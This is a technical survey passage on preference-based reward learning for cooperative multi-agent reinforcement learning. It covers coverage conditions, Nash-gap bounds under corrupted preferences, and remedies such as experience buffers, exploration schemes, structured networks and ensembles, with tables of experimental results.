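The paper's proof uses a game between opponents with rewards from 0 to 1. The two joint actions in the data both have a reward of 0.5, so each label is again equally likely to go either way. Two other joint actions are unseen. One has a reward of 1 and the other 0, and these rewards are swapped between two versions of the game. The proof measures a policy by its Nash gap, the sum of what each player could gain by switching alone. For any pair of strategies, the gaps in the two versions add up to 1, so the gap is at least 0.5 in one of them.

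As in the games that Cui and Du studied, the data must also cover each agent's solo deviations, a condition called unilateral coverage. The paper proves that an algorithm can then find an approximate equilibrium. For each candidate policy, the algorithm takes the highest plausible value of each agent's best solo deviation and subtracts the lowest plausible value of following the policy. It sums these differences across agents and returns the policy with the smallest total.

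Suppose every reward in the table must lie between 0 and 10. For BB, agent 1 could get as much as 10 by switching, so the estimated gap is 4. For AA, neither agent could gain by switching, so the gap is 0 and the algorithm returns AA.

Now suppose that AA is the missing entry and both mismatches have a reward of 0. The data then show that neither agent gains by switching away from BB on its own, so BB has a gap of 0 and the algorithm returns it. This answer is correct because BB is an equilibrium, but if the true reward for AA is 10, the team gets 4 less than it could. For a team with a shared reward, unilateral coverage can be enough to establish that no agent should switch alone, but not that the team has found its best joint action.

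### Tests on fixed data sets

The algorithm in this proof is too inefficient to run, so the researchers tested a simpler one. They combined episodes played by fully trained experts, partly trained agents and random agents with episodes in which one partly trained agent joined a team of experts. A program labelled pairs of whole episodes using their true returns. The numbers below are average returns (higher is better). In Overcooked, two agents prepare food together; in Reference, each agent knows only its partner's target; and in Spread, agents cover landmarks.

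| Data | Overcooked | Reference | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal parts of all four kinds | 238.9 | −18.9 | −21.2 |
| Half expert, a quarter with one weaker agent, a quarter random | 221.8 | −18.8 | −21.0 |
| Three quarters expert, a quarter random | 35.3 | −18.8 | −21.0 |
| Expert only | 3.4 | −29.0 | −21.0 |

The middle two rows are the best test of solo deviations, because they differ only in whether a quarter of the data comes from experts or from teams with one weaker agent. In Overcooked, the deviations raised the return from 35 to 222, and the return rose similarly with a second learning algorithm. In Reference and Spread, they made no difference. Reference did need some bad play, because comparing experts with other experts gave the reward model too little contrast to make useful predictions. In a fourth task, Tag, where predators chase prey, a larger share of expert play mattered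 more than variety.

The paper adds two techniques. The first deals with labels that cover whole episodes. They settle only the total reward, so a model can fit them by putting nearly all of it on one step, which is hard to learn from. The researchers therefore penalise differences between the predicted rewards of neighbouring steps:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(R_\psi(s_t, a_t) - R_\psi(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\big)^2\Big].$$

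The other technique discourages unfamiliar behaviour. A separate model $\pi_b$ learns to imitate the data, and the agents' reward on each step becomes

$$\tilde{R}_\psi(s, a) + \beta \log \pi_b(a \mid s),$$

where $\tilde{R}_\psi$ is the predicted reward on a standard scale and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The results below are averages over ten runs on the most varied data.

| Task | Both techniques | No smoothing | No penalty on unfamiliar actions |
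|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | −20.8 | −22.2 | −22.6 |
| Reference | −18.9 | −21.9 | −19.7 |
| Tag | 28.9 | 30.8 | 4.1 |
| Overcooked | 238.9 | 240.0 | 0.0 |

Smoothing helped in Spread and Reference but not in Tag or Overcooked. The penalty helped in all four tasks, and in Overcooked the agents achieved nothing without it. These results give little evidence that the learned reward works well on its own. In Tag and Overcooked, any joint action to which the imitation model gave less than a 37% chance received the maximum penalty, so the agents stayed close to the recorded play. The penalty also limits errors in the network that predicts returns, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from avoiding the reward model's mistakes.

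### Corrupted preferences

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) studies what can still be learned if some of the comparisons are false. An attacker sees the whole data set and may change a fraction $\epsilon$ of it in any way, including the recorded play and the labels. The other labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. The paper also assumes that rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, which is a strong simplification compared with a neural network.

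For $n$ agents and $m$ comparisons, they prove bounds on the Nash gap that grow as follows, leaving out other factors:

| What the uncorrupted data cover | Growth of the bound |
|---|---|
| Every direction in the space of features | $n\,\epsilon^{1-o(1)} + n/\sqrt{m}$ |
| An equilibrium and each agent's solo deviations | $n\sqrt{\epsilon} + n/\sqrt{m}$ |

More data shrinks the second term in each row but not the first, so some damage from the attack can remain however large the data set is. This damage is nearly proportional to $\epsilon$ with full coverage but to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ with unilateral coverage, where reducing the corruption to a quarter only halves the damage. Whether a better algorithm could improve on the square root is an open question.

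Rare unilateral deviations are a weak point. If one makes up 1% of the data, an attacker who can change 1% of the data can rewrite every record of it. The bounds therefore get looser as coverage gets thinner. The full-coverage bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with episode length, so it is of little practical use for long tasks.

Both algorithms have to search through all joint policies, which isn't feasible. Nika and colleagues therefore give a third algorithm for finding a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal can coordinate the agents and no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. This algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is much faster, and keeps the $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ rate under unilateral coverage.

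### Fixed data and continuing training

The theorems on unilateral coverage and corruption, and the experiments in Overcooked and the related tasks, concern fixed data sets that the agents can't add to. In Ackermann and colleagues' work, the policy produces new responses, but nobody labels them. The Atari cycle and the experiment by Wolf and colleagues add labels on new behaviour, but both involve a single agent.

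The theorems don't automatically apply to a team that trains alongside its reward model, because they assume that the policies behind the data were fixed beforehand. In joint training, the reward model influences which examples come next. Coverage can also shrink as the policies settle. If each of two agents leaves BB only 1% of the time, a given solo deviation makes up about 1% of the records. However, a team that is still training can try the missing joint action and ask for a label, which is impossible with a fixed data set.

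A recent method for teams does collect preferences during training. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026) give each agent its own reward model and its own teacher, which may be a person or a set of rules. The team trains on the sum of the reward models' outputs. On several benchmark tasks and a simulated phone production line, these agents performed comparably to agents trained on the true reward.

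The theory behind the method begins with an idealised procedure that takes each agent in turn and tries every alternative policy for it while the others keep theirs. If the agent's teacher prefers the result, the agent adopts the new policy. The procedure stops when no teacher prefers any change by its agent alone, so the final policies form a Nash equilibrium. Trying every alternative for each agent provides unilateral coverage, but the team can still get stuck at an inferior equilibrium such as BB.

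Mu and colleagues also assume that each teacher has consistent preferences over any two clips of equal length. But in their practical method, teachers label only the clips that the team produces, so a solo switch that the agents have stopped trying gets no label either.

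## Ways to keep predictions accurate off the agents' path

Once agents stop trying a joint action, they produce no new records of it. A designer can keep the old records, make the agents try the action again, or choose a network architecture that generalizes from other actions. The designer can also avoid querying the reward model about such actions, or estimate which of its predictions are unreliable. Where simulator replay is available, it supplies the missing rewards directly. Importance weighting makes old records count as if the current policies had produced them.

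### Keeping old records

An experience buffer stores past steps so that a central reward network can train on them again. These records stay correct because the network's target is fixed. The buffer uses memory and computation but requires no extra play.

If a tenth of the records for a state come from the start of training, when every agent acted at random, then each joint action has on average at least a tenth of its uniform share of that state's records. The worst coverage ratio against uniform joint actions is therefore at most 10, however large the team. This doesn't help in states that only trained agents reach, because the early play contains no records of them. A buffer that deletes its oldest records first will lose the early random play, which is the most varied.

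Old records can do harm if the network is too simple to fit everything. Take the two-agent game in which AA pays 10, BB pays 6 and a mismatch pays 0. Suppose each agent now plays A 1% of the time, and fit the model that adds one term per agent:

| Training data | Prediction for AA (true: 10) | Prediction for a mismatch (true: 0) | Prediction for BB (true: 6) | Mean squared error on current play |
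|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current play only | −5.68 | 0.16 | 6.00 | 0.025 |
| 90% current play, 10% uniform | 3.62 | 4.72 | 5.82 | 0.48 |

The prediction for AA improves by more than 9, but the error on the agents' own play becomes 19 times as large. Dr.ReinforceR depends mainly on accuracy there, so it could do worse with the buffer. A network flexible enough to represent the whole reward function would avoid this trade-off.

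Critics and private networks have a different problem, because their correct outputs change with the teammates' policies. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that each predict their own return and treat their teammates as part of the environment. To avoid the problem, earlier researchers had kept replay buffers short or done without them. One repair is importance weighting, which weights each record by the probability that the teammates would take their recorded actions now, divided by the probability when the record was made. If seven teammates are each twice as likely to take those actions now, the record's weight is 128, so a few records can dominate the training. The other repair gives the network a "fingerprint", a short extra input indicating a record's age, so that it can learn different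 predictions for different stages of training. Both repairs made buffers usable in StarCraft combat.

A central reward network needs neither repair, but none of the Dr.ReinforceR experiments compares training with and without a buffer.

### Making the agents explore

Suppose each of $N$ agents has $k$ actions and, with probability $\varepsilon$, ignores its policy and picks one at random. An action that its policy never picks then has probability $\varepsilon/k$. The data cover joint actions worst when every agent's action is of this kind, and the coverage ratio is then

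$$\frac{(1/k)^N}{(\varepsilon/k)^N} = \left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^N.$$

If each agent acts at random a tenth of the time, the ratio is $10^N$, which is 1,000 for three agents and 100 million for eight.

Now suppose the agents share one random signal, so that with probability $\varepsilon$ they all act at random on the same step. Every joint action then has a probability of at least $\varepsilon/k^N$, and the worst ratio is at most

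$$\frac{1/k^N}{\varepsilon/k^N} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon} = 10.$$

Exploration reduces reward more when the agents have to coordinate closely, unless they explore jointly. Suppose each agent has five actions, and the team has learned the only joint action that earns a reward of 1, with all others earning 0. If each agent independently chooses at random 10% of the time, it takes the right action 92% of the time, because a random choice is right one time in five. The average reward is therefore $0.92^N$ for $N$ agents, or 0.78 for three and 0.51 for eight. If the agents all explore at the same time instead, the average is about 0.90 for either team. When the reward is a sum of separate contributions, both kinds of exploration reduce it by 8%.

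Joint exploration therefore looks better on both counts, but it suits Dr.ReinforceR poorly, because that method queries joint actions that differ from the team's in only one agent's choice. The table compares the options in the example with a single rewarded joint action, using eight agents. In the third option, one randomly chosen agent acts at random on a tenth of the steps.

| Who explores | Worst ratio against uniform joint actions | How often a given solo switch occurs | Reward lost |
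|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent separately, 10% of the time | 100 million | 1.1% of steps | 49% |
| All agents together, on 10% of steps | 10 | 1 step in 3.9 million | 10% |
| One agent at a time, on 10% of steps | No limit | 0.25% of steps | 8% |

Separate exploration at a rate of 1.3% does about as well as the third option. It also loses 8%, and a given switch by one agent alone occurs on 0.24% of steps. A low rate of separate exploration is therefore a reasonable choice for Dr.ReinforceR. Joint exploration is more useful when several agents have to change together. If two agents have settled on BB, exploring jointly a tenth of the time produces AA on 2.5% of steps, compared with 0.25% for separate exploration at the same rate.

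Exploration also complicates the policy update, because REINFORCE requires data from the current policies. One solution is to set aside some episodes for exploration and use them only to train the reward network. Exploration then lowers reward only in those episodes, and the finished team doesn't have to explore.

Moghaddasi describes a method called CLEAN that avoids such losses by calculating the results of exploratory actions instead of taking them. Each agent takes the action it currently considers best, and a known formula gives the score the team would have earned had that agent acted differently. Exploration therefore adds no noise for the teammates. But if a learned network replaces the formula, its scores for the alternative actions are guesses, because the agents' play no longer provides data on them.

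### Asking only where data exist

An algorithm can also choose its queries to suit the data. Huang (2027), in *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control*, does this with a method called SAFE. An agent that controls a steering angle has infinitely many actions, so an algorithm can't query them all as COMA does. SAFE draws one action $\bar{a}^i$ at random from the agent's own experience buffer and uses it as the default action:

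$$A^i = Q(s, a) - Q(s, \langle a^{-i}, \bar{a}^i \rangle).$$

The actions in the agent's buffer change as its behaviour changes. Huang argues that the critic will have trained on these actions enough to predict their returns well.

In the tests, a group of cars drove close together towards oncoming obstacle vehicles. Each setting had three runs, and these were the collision rates after training:

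| Controlled cars and obstacles | SAFE | COMA | Best of the five comparison methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 2.9% | 85.9% | 4.8% |
| 3 and 2 | 6.7% | 99.3% | 75.9% |
| 5 and 2 | 8.2% | 100% | 98.1% |
| 7 and 2 | 9.1% | 42.3% | 29.3% |

The differences are very large, but SAFE could steer by any angle, while the other methods chose among five commands, such as "left lane" and "slower". Huang's further tests on the three-car task are more informative because every method could steer freely. SAFE did better than a version with a fixed default angle of zero, a version that used the average of 32 stored actions, and a version of COMA that queried randomly sampled actions.

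How SAFE achieves this is less clear. A single stored action worked better than averaging the predictions for 30 to 100 of them, and Huang attributes this to bias added by the averaging. But Huang also proves that a baseline adds no bias if it doesn't depend on the agent's current action, and an average of such baselines doesn't depend on it either. Each policy outputs a single angle, and if the update follows the slope of the critic's prediction with respect to that angle, subtracting a term that doesn't contain the angle leaves the slope unchanged. The default action might still matter through the parameters that the agents share, but the experiments don't establish this.

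SAFE also draws default actions from everything the agent has done, regardless of state. Suppose an agent steers left in half of all states and right in the other half. In a state where it steers right only 1% of the time, half of the default actions would still steer right, giving a coverage ratio of 50. This may matter little in the driving task, because each car came to favour one narrow range of angles. In other tasks, it would be safer to draw from records of similar states, or to weight the queries by the current policy, as the aristocrat utility does.

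A finite list of actions makes it possible to query them all, but doesn't ensure that the data include them. Huang's case for SAFE starts from the premise that agents try each discrete action often enough in every state to avoid inaccurate predictions, but the wildfire experiments contradict this. In half of Moghaddasi's policies trained on learned credit, every action's score had reached the limit of 10 or −10. An action at −10 is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times less likely than one at 10, while a whole training run had only 3 million agent steps. A critic also needs data on each action combined with the relevant actions of the teammates, and these combinations are much rarer than the action alone.

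### Networks with a built-in structure

A structured network represents the team's reward as a sum of small terms, each depending on only a few agents. With eight agents and five actions each, there are 390,625 joint actions but only 28 pairs of agents, each with 25 combinations of actions, so a sum over pairs has 700 numbers to learn for each state. If each agent explores independently a tenth of the time, the worst coverage ratio for a pair's actions is $10^2 = 100$, regardless of team size. When the true reward is such a sum, the network can correctly predict the reward for joint actions the team has never played.

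Castellini and colleagues tested this idea in their 2019 experiments on one-step games with six agents and uniformly random data. Besides the Climb Game, they included these:

- In a firefighting game, each agent fights a fire at one of two nearby houses.
- In Aloha, islands decide whether to broadcast a message, and neighbouring broadcasts interfere.
- In a dispersion game, the agents have to split evenly between two actions.

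The table shows how many of the best choices each model identified, averaged over ten runs.

| Game | Number of best choices | Separate output for each joint action | One term per agent | One term per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighting | 779 | 656 | 700 | 779 |
| Aloha | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Dispersion | 20 | 20 | 5 | 20 |

The sum over pairs found every best choice in all three games. Firefighting had 8,192 combinations of situation and joint action, too many for the unstructured model to learn reliably in the available training time.

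The results were very different in the Platonia Dilemma, where the team earns 6 if exactly one agent sends a telegram and 0 otherwise. Every structured model ranked the case in which nobody sends one highest, although it pays nothing. Least squares explains why. Since the agents are interchangeable, the best sum of one term per agent is a straight line in the number of senders, and the best sum over pairs is a quadratic curve:

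| Number of senders | True reward | One term per agent | One term per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.81 | 5.63 |
| 1 | 6 | 2.06 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.31 | 1.13 |

Rewards are higher with one sender than with several, and both curves extend this trend to zero senders, which is only one joint action in 64. Adding pair terms reduces the mean squared error from 2.21 to 1.69 but doubles the mistaken prediction for zero senders. In the calculation, adding groups of three gives no further improvement. The experiment matches these results, with errors of 2.22 for single agents and 1.69 for both pairs and groups of three.

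A model with the wrong structure can extrapolate worse even as its average fit improves, and better coverage of the data may not help. In a two-step game in *QMIX* (2018), the agents acted entirely at random during training, so their preferences couldn't skew the data. A model that summed one term per agent still led them to a reward of 7 when 8 was available. Larger networks don't solve this problem either. Wang and colleagues enlarged two structured models in a small matrix game, and neither could represent the payoffs accurately.

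In *Analysing factorizations of action-value networks for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2021) name sparse values and very tight coordination as reasons factored models can fail. The Dr.ReinforceR preprint suggests structured reward networks as an improvement. These networks are a good choice when the designer knows which agents affect each part of the reward, as in firefighting, but a risky default otherwise.

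### Using disagreement among networks

Another approach is to train several reward networks from different starting weights and compare their predictions. Where data are plentiful, the networks should agree. Where data are missing, each one depends on its own starting point, so they may disagree. Let $\bar{R}$ be their average prediction and $\sigma$ the standard deviation among them. If the predictions serve as the reward, there are two opposite ways to use $\sigma$:

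$$\bar{R} + \beta\sigma \ \text{ for exploration}, \qquad \bar{R} - \beta\sigma \ \text{ for caution},$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the disagreement counts.

Suppose five networks predict 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 for AA, and all predict 6 for BB. Both averages are 6, but the predictions for AA have a standard deviation of 2.8. With $\beta = 1$, adding the standard deviation to encourage exploration gives AA a value of 8.8, so the team tries it, and the new records bring the predictions closer together. Subtracting it for caution gives AA a value of 3.2, so the team stays with BB and the predictions for AA remain far apart. Exploration is suitable in a simulator, where a bad joint action does little harm, while caution is better for fixed data or tasks in which a mistake could do serious damage.

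Dr.ReinforceR subtracts the predicted reward, so for later steps, adding the disagreement to that prediction would drive agents away from uncertain states. On the current step, it would have no effect on average, so a designer who wants exploration there has to change the reward or the choice of actions.

*Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the cautious approach to games with a fixed data set. The method trains several networks to predict the game's transitions and rewards, and uses the range of their predictions to measure uncertainty. This assumes that the networks disagree where the data provide little information.

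That assumption can fail because models can agree and all be wrong. In the two-agent game with 1% of A, every fully trained model with one term per agent predicts −5.68 for AA, whatever its starting weights, and this is wrong by more than 15. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that reward models for language tasks disagreed about the same responses after identical training. But those models shared one frozen language model and differed only in small output layers, so an error in the shared part could affect all of them without causing disagreement.

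Exploration based on disagreement has had mixed results in teams. *Ensemble-MIX* (Danino and Shimkin, 2025) gave each agent several critics and made the agent more likely to take actions on which its critics disagreed. But a teammate's random choices also make the critics disagree, even where more data wouldn't help. Making the agents' choices more random in a predator–prey task raised the variance among the critics by 44%. It raised kurtosis, which measures how much of the spread comes from a few extreme values, by only 4%. The table compares the two as exploration signals on three StarCraft maps and a car-following task (higher scores are better).

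| Task | No added exploration | Guided by variance | Guided by kurtosis | Guided by kurtosis, five critics per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| MMM2 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| MMM3 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Car-following | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

Using variance, the more obvious signal, worked worse than adding no exploration on all four tasks, though only slightly worse on the last. Using kurtosis worked better with the full set of critics but much worse with only five, so the gain depends on training many networks.

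Central reward networks receive every agent's action as input, so a teammate's random choice changes the input instead of adding noise to the target. They might therefore give a less noisy signal than these critics. This is a good reason to try ensembles with Dr.ReinforceR, but Danino and Shimkin's experiments don't test it.

### Letting the network learn first

The last remedy holds the policies still, or slows them down, while the reward network learns. The earlier model of a race between the network and the policies shows how much this can help. In that model, the agent should choose A, but the network overpredicts the reward that follows A by 5, and the update favours B until the error falls below 1. Suppose the agent keeps choosing A half the time until then. If each visit removes a fraction $\kappa$ of the error, the wait is about

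$$\frac{\ln 5}{0.5\,\kappa}$$

episodes. That is 32 episodes for $\kappa = 0.1$ and about 3,200 for $\kappa = 0.001$. Without the wait, the agent with the slowest network almost abandoned A.

The wait takes training time, and it corrects predictions only in states that the unfinished policies reach. A program could repeat the process during training by pausing the policies whenever the error on queried pairs gets too large. To measure this error, it would need to hold out some exploratory records from fitting.

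Castellini and colleagues don't test the effect of timing separately. Changing how fast critics learn has not been enough. Moghaddasi tried 12 critic settings under the earlier wildfire rules, including doubling the learning rate and doubling the network's width, with three runs per setting. None did better than the shared reward.

### How strong the evidence is

Most of these remedies have support from calculations or related methods, but not from tests on a reward network that learns alongside a team.

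| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Experience buffer | Loss of records from earlier behaviour | Strong argument for central reward networks, but no direct test |
| Separate exploration at a low rate | Missing solo switches | Exact calculation, with indirect support from fixed data sets |
| Joint exploration | Missing combinations of several agents' switches | Exact calculation only |
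| Default actions from experience | Queries about actions with few records | Large gains in one driving task, with three runs per setting and an unclear cause |
| Structured network | Too many joint actions to learn separately | Good in controlled one-step games, where the wrong structure also caused severe errors |
| Disagreement used for exploration | Not knowing where data are missing | Mixed results with critics on four tasks |
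| Disagreement used for caution | Reliance on unreliable predictions | Plausible for fixed data, but untested in Dr.ReinforceR |
| Network learns before the policies | Early errors that drive agents away | Simple model, but no separate test |

None of these remedies repairs the bias in Dr.ReinforceR's update rule, and more accurate predictions can even increase it.
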